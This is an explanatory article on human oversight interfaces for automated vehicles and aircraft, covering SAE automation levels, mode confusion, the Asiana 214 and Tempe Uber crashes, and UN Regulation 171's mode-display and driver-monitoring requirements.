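# Human oversight interfaces and AI disclosure in safety-critical automated systems

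## Why people lose track of automation they are meant to supervise

Human oversight of an automated system is the ability of an assigned person to understand, monitor, overrule and stop that system while it is in use. It matters most in safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure or kill, such as cars, airliners, industrial plants and software that advises doctors. Oversight depends on an interface, which is the displays, lamps, sounds and controls that give a person information about the machine and let them command it. AI disclosure is the related practice of telling people that an AI system is present or is taking part in a decision or conversation. Operators, buyers and people who encounter a machine without operating it need both.

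Automation usually changes the human's role rather than replacing the human altogether. The role can change several times in an hour, and people lose track of which one they currently have. Cars are a good example because ordinary drivers go through these changes on public roads without special training.

### One drive

In 2024 a Californian commuter could buy a Mercedes-Benz S-Class with a feature called Drive Pilot. She drives to the freeway by hand. On the ramp she switches on driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while she watches the road. According to Thubron's *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*, Drive Pilot worked only below 40 mph, in heavy traffic, in clear daylight and on freeways that Mercedes had approved. When traffic thickens and the other conditions hold, she can switch on Drive Pilot, an automated driving system (ADS)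 that performs the whole driving task. She may watch a video on the central display, but she may not nap or move her seat. When the jam clears, the system issues a takeover request, a demand that she resume driving by hand. She has about ten seconds to respond, based on the test drive in WHO 13's *Mercedes’ Drive Pilot could safely free up time for freeway commuters*.

Each of these states is a mode, which determines what the system controls and what it leaves to the person. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode is active or what that mode does. It can also affect people other than the driver.

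| Stage of the drive | The driver needs to know | A police officer outside needs to know | The buyer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | That no automation is steering or controlling speed | That the person in the seat is driving | Which features the car has and what each one demands of the driver |
| Driver assistance | That she must watch the road although the car is steering | That the person in the seat is still responsible for watching the road | That this feature never frees the driver to look away |
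| Automated driving | That she may look away but must stay awake and able to respond | That a driver watching a video may be within the rules | On which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the feature works, and who answers for a crash |
| Takeover | That the request has come, and how long she has | Whether the person or the system is driving now | How much warning the car gives, and what happens if nobody responds |

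Hands-free driver assistance and automated driving look alike to a police officer looking through a windscreen, so Mercedes fitted turquoise lamps that light up outside the car while Drive Pilot is active. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reports finding cars in a Chinese shopping mall that had turquoise lamps but only driver assistance. If such cars reach the road, he argues, an officer who sees someone playing a video game at the wheel can answer the question of whether that person should be paying attention only with "maybe no but also maybe yes".

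### The SAE levels

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The taxonomy separates controlling steering and speed from watching the surroundings and responding to them. It also classifies systems by who provides the fallback, the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design.

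At Level 0 the person does all the driving, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature controls both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the feature's mistakes. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, and the person becomes a fallback user, who must be ready to resume driving on request. A Level 4 system provides its own fallback on certain roads and in certain conditions, and a Level 5 system does so wherever a human could drive.

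The duty to watch the road therefore ends between Level 2 and Level 3. A weaker duty, which SAE International calls receptivity, replaces it. The standard gives the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it. A Level 2 driver must notice a hazard unprompted and act at once, whereas a Level 3 user can wait for a request to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing it. The user must still react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. If the user fails to respond, the car may stop in its lane, because a Level 3 system need not be able to reach a safe stopping place by itself in every case.

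The automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. It describes the role the designer intended for the person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control manages the speed is still the driver. The manufacturer sets the level, and SAE International notes that people cannot determine it by observation. Two cars could behave identically for an hour even though one manufacturer expects the driver to watch the road and the other does not. Buyers and police officers therefore need the manufacturer to tell them the level.

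For now, the market is moving towards systems that require more of the driver. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports BMW dropping its Level 3 feature from the revised 7 Series and forecasts that Mercedes will do the same with two models, because the features were expensive and worked in few places. Mercedes has since left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the revised S-Class. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company is still developing a faster Level 3 successor, without a firm date. Meanwhile, both makers are selling or preparing more capable Level 2 systems, which work on far more roads than Drive Pilot did but require the driver to watch the road at all times.

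### The oversight chain

One can judge how much depends on a person's attention by what happens when that person does nothing. A machine that needs human approval waits. In SAE International's example, a driverless car stops before a large object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. If a person only monitors the machine and can intervene, as a Level 2 driver does, the machine carries on whether it is right or wrong. A Level 4 car's safety does not depend on anything its passenger does. The Level 3 fallback user has almost nothing to do until the car asks her to take over, and then she must respond urgently.

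Requiring approval for every input adds work. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, considered a rule of "management by consent" for airliner cockpits, under which every member of the team, human and machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. They thought the rule could help crews predict what the automation would do next, but that having everyone check every input would defeat the purpose of installing automation to lighten the work.

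Wherever a human does have a live role, oversight works as a chain. The system signals its state or a problem. The person notices the signal, understands it, decides what to do and acts. The system then obeys. Each step takes time, and the times must satisfy a simple condition:

*t*(signal) + *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(obey) < *T*

Here *T* is the time from when the problem becomes detectable to when no action can prevent harm. At 40 mph, a car travels about 180 metres during a ten-second handover. At 130 km/h, the top speed that UN rules now allow for Level 3 motorway systems, it travels about 360 metres. Researchers have timed drivers as they take over, and the slow drivers matter more for safety than the average one.

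Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test drive of a Mercedes GLS in which the reviewer had trouble seeing a status signal but was able to take over when he needed to. The car turned a pair of small green hands grey to show that hands-free driving had begun. In bright sunlight the reviewer struggled to see the change on the head-up display, and the steering wheel blocked his view of the same symbol on the instrument panel. Later the car began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle that it had failed to detect. Because the system had missed the hazard, it could not warn the reviewer, who had to notice the vehicle himself. He grabbed the wheel and the car yielded easily, though as a journalist on a test drive he had every reason to be watching.

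Some failures unfold within a few seconds and without warning, too fast for any person to respond. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that such failures require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She added that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide that response and society cannot accept the consequences of failure.

### Why the chain breaks

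Bainbridge's larger argument was about slower failures, which a human is supposed to catch. She wrote mainly about process plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator, who also had to watch the automation and take over when it failed. The irony she described is that automation erodes the abilities an operator needs to monitor it and take over.

Operators who only monitor an automated process first lose their manual skill, because physical skills decay without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may handle the controls like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. They also know less about the current state of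 the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly can't prepare this way and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge based her paper's argument on earlier studies, and only part of it applies to cars. A commuter who steers by hand for part of every trip will keep her basic skills better than an operator who seldom touches the controls, but she can lose track of the surrounding traffic after looking away for a few minutes. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Drivers who learn in cars that do most of the steering could also lack manual skills.

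Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. *Underload on the Road*, a later study of partially automated driving, reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. People still detect some rare events, though fewer and less reliably, so Bainbridge's "cannot" is a little strong. The decline is worse when events are rare and the task is undemanding, as is the case with good driver assistance on a quiet motorway.

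People also check a machine less when its reliability has earned their trust, a tendency researchers call complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make people worse at supervising it. Safety improves overall only if failures decline faster than people's ability to catch them, and a feature's level of automation does not determine whether that happens.

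Even an alert and experienced person can misunderstand what an automated system is doing. Sarter and Woods, who studied airline pilots, borrowed from earlier work the idea of a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active one. They added the idea of mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Older devices changed mode only when someone gave a command. The flight management systems in newer airliners could also change mode when the aircraft reached a preset altitude, or to keep it out of an unsafe state, so pilots had to notice changes they had not asked for.

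The 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore followed this pattern. A pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one previously selected. Because it was that close, the selection also activated a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and altitude limits programmed earlier do not apply. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the selected altitude, did not expect the mode to change and so missed the indication on the display. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the aircraft to respond with its engines at idle.

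Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulated flight. During an aborted take-off, 65 per cent did not realise that the automatic throttle controlled the engines' thrust, and so did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four followed standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. The researchers designed the scenario to expose such gaps, so the figures do not measure how often pilots make these errors on ordinary flights. They do show that training and professional experience offer limited protection, which is discouraging for motorists because they have neither.

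Automation bias is a different weakness, because it affects what people do with information they could have checked. Mosier and colleagues, as quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, define it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice from the machine, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Experiments on electronic prescribing, among them *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, have found both.

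Even a well-rested, conscientious doctor can accept a wrong recommendation in the first minute of a shift. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests that language models may increase this risk because their fluent, coherent recommendations make surgeons less likely to work out an alternative. Omission errors are harder to design against because the machine presents nothing for the person to question. A driver makes one by treating the absence of a warning as proof that the road is clear, even before any hazard appears on the display.

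## How a system shows its operator which mode is active

Airliners have the most developed way of showing people what automation is doing. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of short codes, usually runs across the top of each pilot's main flight display. Pilots select most modes on a separate panel. According to *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, training programmes teach them to check the strip after each selection, in case the system is not doing what they intended.

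The strip separates active modes from armed ones. An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, and most systems show it in green. An armed mode, often shown in white or blue, becomes active automatically once a certain condition holds. Suppose a crew is flying a fixed heading towards the localizer, a radio beam aligned with the runway. The strip shows HDG as active and LOC as armed. When the aircraft reaches the beam, LOC turns green and the aircraft follows the beam without further input from the crew.

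Arming a mode gives the crew notice of the change, but other mode changes come with less notice. Selecting one mode can change another as a side effect, as happened to the crew at Bangalore, and a system can revert to a simpler mode when it cannot continue in the current one.

### Why a switch does not count

*Flight guidance system* (14 CFR 25.1329), the US rule for large airliners, requires an indication of the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". Each pilot must be able to see it in all expected lighting. The small grey hands in the Mercedes GLS might not have met that requirement in bright sunlight. The same paragraph of the rule, (i), also states that "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication." The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had imposed the same ban in *Flight director systems* (1977), a rule for equipment that displays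 steering guidance to pilots.

A switch shows the last request, but the system may have rejected that request, or accepted it and changed mode since. To work out the active mode from the switch, a pilot would have to remember what had happened since she moved it. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), calls for a positive indication that the autopilot is engaged, which should not require "undue attention or recall". It also notes that newer systems have more modes and more automatic changes between them, which makes a switch a less reliable guide than it was in 1977.

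The rule treats disengagement as more urgent than a change of mode. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a warning by both sight and sound, even if one of them disengaged it on purpose. When the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, disengages, each pilot must receive a caution. The appropriate alert is less clear when the autothrottle stays switched on but stops controlling thrust, as it does in one mode on the Boeing 777.

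### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aviation writer James Albright reprints much of its second-by-second timeline in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (2020).

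Earlier in the approach, the crew had followed the mode changes well. When they armed the localizer mode, the instructor in the right-hand seat announced it. The aircraft captured the beam 41 seconds later and changed mode automatically, and the instructor called out that change within 13 seconds.

The aircraft was too high, however. The pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, wanted to descend faster and selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. He had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. An account by the Flight Safety Foundation suggests he had forgotten that he set it less than a minute earlier. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This override put the autothrottle into a mode called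 HOLD, in which its motors have no power and it controls neither thrust nor speed.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Autothrottle mode on the display |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | The pilot selects flight level change and the thrust levers start to move forward | THR (thrust) |
| 77 | With the autopilot off, the levers reach idle | HOLD, with a green box around it for ten seconds |
| 67 | The crew turns off one of the two flight directors, which display steering guidance | HOLD |
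| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at 137 knots, the selected speed, with its engines still at idle | HOLD |
| 18 | At about 200 feet and 120 knots, the instructor wonders whether the autothrottle is working | HOLD |
| 11 | A caution chimes at 114 knots | HOLD |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the levers forward | HOLD, then THR |

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change, and the NTSB thought the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. If both flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed and held 137 knots, but the instructor left his on.

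The pilot flying told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed whenever it was on, and to resume doing so once he released the levers. He also expected it to add thrust if the aircraft became too slow, as he believed the Airbus he had previously flown would. The 777 has a feature that switches the autothrottle on at low speed, but Roger Cox, who investigated the flight's operations for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that it does not work in HOLD. In any other mode, it would have engaged at about 124 knots.

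HOLD had also appeared several minutes earlier, during an ordinary part of the descent. It was harmless then because the autopilot was controlling speed by raising and lowering the nose. When the pilot selected a different descent mode, the autothrottle automatically returned to speed control. Once the autopilot was off, however, the same word meant that nothing was controlling the speed. The annunciator showed the mode of each component, and the crew had to work this out from the combination.

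The caution chime sounded 66 seconds after the mode changed to HOLD. The NTSB estimated that an attempt to climb away at the chime would probably have succeeded, but the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward about four seconds too late.

Noticing the word HOLD might not have saved them, because a pilot who believes the autothrottle will resume controlling speed when needed has no reason to act. Cox reports that many of the Boeing 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know the autothrottle could become dormant. Investigators also described much the same sequence of inputs to four Asiana instructor captains and asked what the autothrottle would do. Two correctly answered that it would stay in HOLD, one thought it would continue controlling speed, and one did not know.

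People disagree about how much to blame the design. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed. It listed the system's complexity, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed. But according to KQED, it argued that the autothrottle should maintain a safe speed even in HOLD, and US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Albright blames the pilots more than the automation, but he doubts that the display was as clear as investigators tend to assume, because HOLD appeared among many other items that could draw a pilot's attention. He considers the throttle levers a better cue, because a Boeing's autothrottle physically moves them and a pilot with a hand on them would have felt that they were at idle.

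The crew also had a clear day, an airspeed display in front of them, and lights beside the runway showing that they were too low. Even a perfect mode display would have been only one of several things they needed to watch. In a letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked for a review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to produce guidance on more intuitive interfaces. It also asked for low-speed alerts suited to landing. Existing alerts, including the one that chimed on Flight 214, suited cruising flight, where a crew has more height and time to recover. The annunciator remained a concern. In *Autopilot Flight Director System* (2022), the FAA warned operators of the 777 and 787 that crews might mismanage the autopilot flight director system during take-off if it had latched in a mode for holding altitude.

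### What a car must show

Car makers have more freedom than aircraft makers in how they show which mode is active. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 driver assistance. Its introduction calls for a common standard for messages, signals and modes so that drivers can switch safely between makes of car, but the regulation does not supply one.

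Under the original version of the regulation, in force since September 2024, the system is either off or on. When on, it is active if it is helping to drive and in stand-by if it is not. A system in stand-by is passive if it could start assisting now, and inactive if something prevents it, such as a road or weather condition outside its limits.

| Situation | What the driver must learn | Minimum signal |
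|---|---|---|
| The system is on but not assisting | That it is in stand-by | Manufacturer's choice |
| The system is assisting | That it is active, and any manoeuvre it is carrying out | Manufacturer's choice |
| It proposes a manoeuvre for the driver to confirm | What it intends to do | Visual |
| It detects that it is approaching a limit | That the limit is coming, with "appropriate lead time" | Manufacturer's choice |
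| It detects that it has passed a limit | Immediately, that it has gone to stand-by | Manufacturer's choice |
| At a limit, a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally | That the system has reached its limit | Visual, plus sound or vibration (trucks and buses may use a lane departure warning) |
| The whole system fails | That it has failed | Visual |
| One feature fails | Which features remain, or which are missing | Visual |
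| The driver tries to switch on a failed feature | That it has failed and is unavailable | Manufacturer's choice |

The list of required status indications includes active and stand-by but not off, so a driver may have to infer that the system is off when neither is shown. The list also does not distinguish between the two kinds of stand-by, so one symbol could cover both a system that is ready and one that cannot start. When a car stops steering at a limit, the manufacturer may choose what kind of notice the driver gets, whereas an airliner must sound a warning even when a pilot deliberately disconnects the autopilot.

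Other provisions reduce the number of modes a driver can enter by accident. The system must be off after each engine start, whatever the driver selected before. When the driver switches it off, the car must not automatically switch to another system that keeps steering or controlling speed, such as cruise control. Manufacturers must also prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth between active and stand-by.

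One feature of the rule resembles the trap on Flight 214. If the driver overrides the system by pressing the accelerator harder than it does, speed control resumes when she lets go, but if she overrides it by braking harder, speed control stays off until she takes a separate action. The difference makes sense, since a driver who brakes usually has a reason. But a driver who has learned from the accelerator that assistance returns by itself could expect the same after braking. A display that shows only the car's overall status, without separating speed control from steering, could leave her unsure whether speed control is on.

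### Symbols, lights, sounds and vibration

UNECE lets manufacturers use sight, sound and touch separately or in "an appropriate combination". Each suits a different purpose. A symbol can identify a mode precisely, but the driver has to look at it and know what it means. Colour is quicker to take in than a symbol but carries less information. A light in the steering wheel rim is larger than a dashboard symbol and closer to the driver's view of the road, so the driver may notice a change without looking for it. Sound reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, but it soon ends, and a driver who missed or forgot it cannot check it again. Vibration reaches only a driver who is touching the wheel or seat, and it can hardly indicate which of several modes has begun.

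A sensible design would therefore use a steady visual signal for the current mode and add sound or vibration when a change requires action. The regulation's minimum signals partly follow this pattern. It is harder to decide how to signal mode changes that require nothing of the driver. A chime for every one would soon annoy people, and they would learn to ignore it, but the mode change that mattered on Flight 214 was silent.

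More conspicuous signals have drawbacks too. A drafting note on an older steering rule, UN Regulation No. 79, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, contains an objection to a "prominent" message when a car enters a road where it can change lanes automatically. According to the note, the message could distract or annoy the driver when she needs her full attention.

### Two levels in one car

Drivers need the mode display most in a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, because they cannot tell the two apart by how the car moves. If the Level 2 feature is hands-free, the position of the driver's hands gives no clue either. She can then use only the display and her memory to determine whether she must watch the road.

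A driver who thinks the car is in Level 3 when it is in Level 2 looks away from the road when nobody else is responsible for watching it. This is much more dangerous than the opposite mistake, which leads her to watch a road she could have ignored. It also becomes more likely as the Level 2 system improves. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that drivers may come to trust a good assistance system so much that they confuse it with fully automated driving.

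Level 3 lane-keeping systems fall under a separate rule, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which describes them as being in primary control of the vehicle. Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 assistance systems, requires the assistance system's status indication to be "unambiguously distinguishable" from that of any automated driving system in the same car. The assistance system's controls must also be clearly identifiable, for example by their shape, colour or position. The regulation does not require a particular symbol or colour for either level, so two makers could comply with opposite colour schemes. A driver used to one scheme could then misread which mode is active in another car.

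### Measuring mode confusion

Words like "unambiguous" are difficult to enforce without a test. The Dutch infrastructure ministry asked the research organisation TNO to develop one, which Souman, Post and colleagues (2023) describe in *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs* (human-machine interfaces). They found that existing guidelines were fairly specific about matters such as colour and symbol size, but vague about whether people would understand what they saw.

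The Clear and Unambiguous Questionnaire started as 15 items that people rate on a seven-point scale. In an online survey, 99 people used them to judge six displays of varying clarity. Many of the answers overlapped, so the researchers kept only nine items. The answers reflected two factors, whether people could perceive the information and whether they could comprehend it. Another 23 people then watched film clips of a car switching into or out of automated driving, with the road, instrument panel and steering wheel in view. Their scores reliably distinguished a clear version of the display from a deliberately unclear one.

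That was an easy test, since few displays are designed to confuse people. *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, a follow-up by Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025), describes a more demanding one in a driving simulator, which included displays of intermediate quality as well as good and poor ones. The displays covered manual driving, Level 2 with hands on and off the wheel, and Level 3. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a presentation to a UN working group, the questionnaire's validation samples were 23 people and, for the simulator, 38. The presentation concludes that the questionnaire can distinguish clear designs from unclear ones.

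A regulator could use the questionnaire to compare two designs, but not yet to approve or reject one. Souman and colleagues note that it needs a benchmark display for comparison. It also records whether people find a display clear, and someone may find it clear yet be wrong about the mode. The researchers added questions to check comprehension more objectively, but these proved less useful.

*Transparency assessment on level 2 automated vehicle HMIs* used an online survey to test how well people understood displays from several manufacturers. It found no significant difference between the designs, but people with more experience of Level 2 cars understood them better. The designs may have been about equally good, or the test may have been too insensitive to separate them. Either way, a manufacturer that tests a display only on experienced users would probably overestimate how well a first-time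 buyer will understand it.

Asking people to predict what the system will do next is a stricter test, as the answers of the Asiana instructors showed. Watching what people do is stricter still. Some of Sarter and Woods's pilots could have shown knowledge of the modes on a questionnaire after the flight that they had not used in the simulator.

### Showing uncertainty

An indicator that shows only "active" looks the same whether the system is well within its limits or about to reach them. A display could instead show how certain the system is, so that the driver watches more closely as certainty falls. Regulation 171's notice of an approaching limit is a simple version of this, with one step instead of a scale.

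Such a display can reflect only the difficulties that the system detects. The regulation requires manufacturers to document the limits that the system cannot detect and justify why it is still safe. In the Mercedes GLS that missed a fast-approaching vehicle, an uncertainty display based on the same sensors could well have shown high confidence. A driver who had learned to relax when confidence was high would then have been worse off than one with no such display.

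### When nobody looks

The word HOLD was on Flight 214's displays for more than a minute, but none of the pilots took it in. A driver has even less time to read her instruments. When a Level 2 system assesses whether she is watching the road, UNECE rules do not count looking at the dashboard or instrument panel. If she looks at the status display for five seconds at more than 10 km/h, the car must prompt her to look up.

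That request has to include sound or vibration as well as a visual signal, unless the system can confirm that she has seen it. The ordinary status display meets the regulation whether or not she has looked at it.

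## How a system checks that the human is paying attention

A status display doesn't help a driver who is looking at her phone, so newer cars use driver monitoring. Sensors on the steering wheel, a camera or both estimate whether the driver is attentive and able to act. If she seems inattentive, the car prompts her, and if she ignores the prompts, it can stop on its own.

Monitoring limits how long a driver can take to notice a hazard. Without monitoring, a driver who looks away just before a hazard appears won't notice it until she next happens to look up. If the car prompts her after five seconds, she will probably notice the hazard soon afterwards. The limit matters because a car at 120 km/h travels about 170 metres in those five seconds.

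### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo, driven by an experimental automated driving system (ADS) that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if the system made a mistake. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

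The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, and at 39 mph the car covered about 35 centimetres in that time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. According to TTNews, she was watching a video, and an NTSB engineer described her state as "automation complacency".

The usual decline in vigilance cannot be the main explanation if the phone distracted the operator throughout the trip. The investigators also criticised Uber, which relied on her as a safeguard but had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate ways of dealing with their complacency.

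The NTSB recommended that states require companies to apply before testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to include a plan for managing inattentive operators. AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* notes that the NTSB can only recommend such measures. A test operator has an employer who could check on her, but the owner of a private car has no such supervisor, so any check on her attention while she drives has to come from the car.

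### What the sensors measure

The older method senses the driver's hands. A torque sensor measures the slight turning force that hands exert on the steering wheel, while a touch sensor registers contact with the rim. The system treats either signal as evidence that the driver is holding the wheel and could steer if necessary, but neither signal shows where she is looking.

A torque sensor is also easy to fool, because a weight hung from one side of the wheel produces a turning force. Mütze (2024) reports in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that this works in some cars. He also describes a video of American cars in which most of the hand-monitoring systems kept working with nobody in the driver's seat. He concedes that only a highly motivated driver would go that far. But a driver can also satisfy the sensor by keeping one hand on the wheel while reading her messages.

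The newer method uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Eye movement is the better indicator of attention, since a driver can look down at a phone while hardly moving her head. Under Regulation 171, the system must at least track gaze. It may use head position when it cannot determine gaze, or when head position reveals the distraction sooner. The software checks whether the driver is looking at the areas that matter for driving at that moment, which the manufacturer must specify.

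The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the road-safety group where Mütze works on automation, proposed the exclusion of the dashboard from those areas. Touchscreens often display driving information alongside music and apps, so a general exemption for them would have let a driver browse songs for as long as she liked. The separate EU rules on distraction warnings, which apply beyond driver assistance, are much weaker. According to Mütze, they only require a car to detect long looks towards the driver's lap or feet, so they would not cover looks at a phone in a dashboard holder.

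Cameras also have weaknesses. Mütze notes that people can trick them, and that it remains unclear how well they work for all drivers and in all conditions. Regulation 171 deals with part of this problem by requiring that the assistance not become active unless the system can monitor the driver. If the system temporarily loses track of the driver's gaze, the assistance may continue but must not take the car out of its lane.

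The two methods work better together. A camera can detect a driver who is reading with a hand on the wheel, and a wheel sensor can detect one who is watching the road with her hands off the wheel. Neither detects a driver who holds the wheel and looks ahead while thinking about something else. UNECE defines disengagement as the driver's inability to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely, which depends largely on her mental state. But UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that current systems detect physical signs and cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

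### The warning sequence

Regulation 171 is due to replace older requirements in UN Regulation No. 79, under which a car only had to check that the driver was holding the wheel. According to Mütze, the car had to display a warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go, and turn it red and sound an alarm within 30 seconds. After another 30 seconds, the assistance switched off. At 120 km/h, the car could travel two kilometres in that minute with nobody holding the wheel, and the system would then stop steering for a driver who had already ignored 45 seconds of warnings.

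Regulation 171 requires the system to monitor the driver's hands and eyes separately. A driver counts as disengaged if she takes her hands off the wheel, or if her gaze or head turns away from every area that currently matters for driving. The table shows the cumulative deadlines in the original version of the regulation, which apply above 10 km/h. These are the latest times allowed, and a manufacturer may act sooner, skip a stage or issue several warnings at once.

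| Stage | Seconds after eyes leave the road | Seconds after hands leave the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request to look up or hold the wheel | 5 | 5, or 10 if the system can confirm that her eyes are on the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 | 15 or 20 |
| Alert telling her to take direct control | 13 | No separate deadline |
| The car starts to bring itself to a stop | 18 | 25 or 30 |

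Each request requires a different response from the driver. A hands-on request ends when she puts her hands on the wheel, even if she is still looking at her phone, although the camera should then trigger a separate request. An eyes-on request ends once she looks at a relevant area for long enough, which can be as little as 200 milliseconds. The direct control alert is harder to satisfy because it requires her to resume steering immediately without assistance, and sometimes to control the speed too, and it ends only when she has done so.

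If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring it to a safer state when no human takes over. Regulation 171 calls this the driver unavailability response. The car brings itself to a safe stop, and if it has a feature that can propose or initiate lane changes, it must also be able to move towards a slower lane or an emergency lane on a motorway when that is possible and safe. This is much better than switching the assistance off, which leaves neither a human nor the system driving. However, a car at 120 km/h can still travel 600 metres after the driver looks away from the road before the manoeuvre begins.

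### Brief glances and repeat offenders

A driver can meet a deadline of this kind while barely watching the road. If she repeatedly looked at her phone for 4.9 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds, her eyes would be off the road about 96 per cent of the time, yet she would never reach the five-second limit. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets, but its original version leaves the details to them.

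The first major revision, the 01 series of amendments, is more specific. It has been binding since 26 September 2025 on the countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). The amended text appears in the Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). If a driver looks up after a request and then looks away again for at least one second within the next two, the car must repeat the request immediately. Manufacturers must also design the system to prevent misuse, such as tapping the wheel to silence a hands-on request without taking hold of it.

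The revision also tightened the lockout, which temporarily stops an inattentive driver from using the assistance. The original version required a lockout only after the driver's inattention had triggered more than one driver unavailability response, and the lockout then lasted for the rest of the drive. So a driver could ignore every warning until her car stopped itself on a motorway, and the regulation would still allow her to switch the assistance back on.

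Under the 01 series, the car locks the driver out of the system after one such stop, two direct control alerts caused by prolonged inattention, or three of the stronger requests within 30 minutes. The manufacturer must also set a limit on how many ordinary requests a driver can incur in a given period, and justify it to the approval authority. The lockout lasts at least 30 minutes while the car is running, and the car must ask the driver to read the instructions for the system. Losing the feature for half an hour is inconvenient on a long motorway trip, so the driver has a reason to respond to the early requests, which she could otherwise ignore without consequence.

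### Hands-free driving

The original version effectively ruled out hands-free driving, since the car had to ask for the driver's hands within ten seconds at most. The 01 series lets manufacturers withhold hands-on requests on motorways at up to 130 km/h. As the hands no longer provide evidence of attention, the rules for the eyes become stricter. Between 10 and 60 km/h the limit remains five seconds, and it then falls in a straight line to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. For a speed *v* in km/h between 60 and 130, the limit in seconds is:

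*t* = 5 − 1.5 × (*v* − 60) / 70

At 100 km/h, the first request comes after about 4.1 seconds. This time shortens as speed increases, but the car still travels farther before the request, from 83 metres at 60 km/h to 126 metres at 130 km/h.

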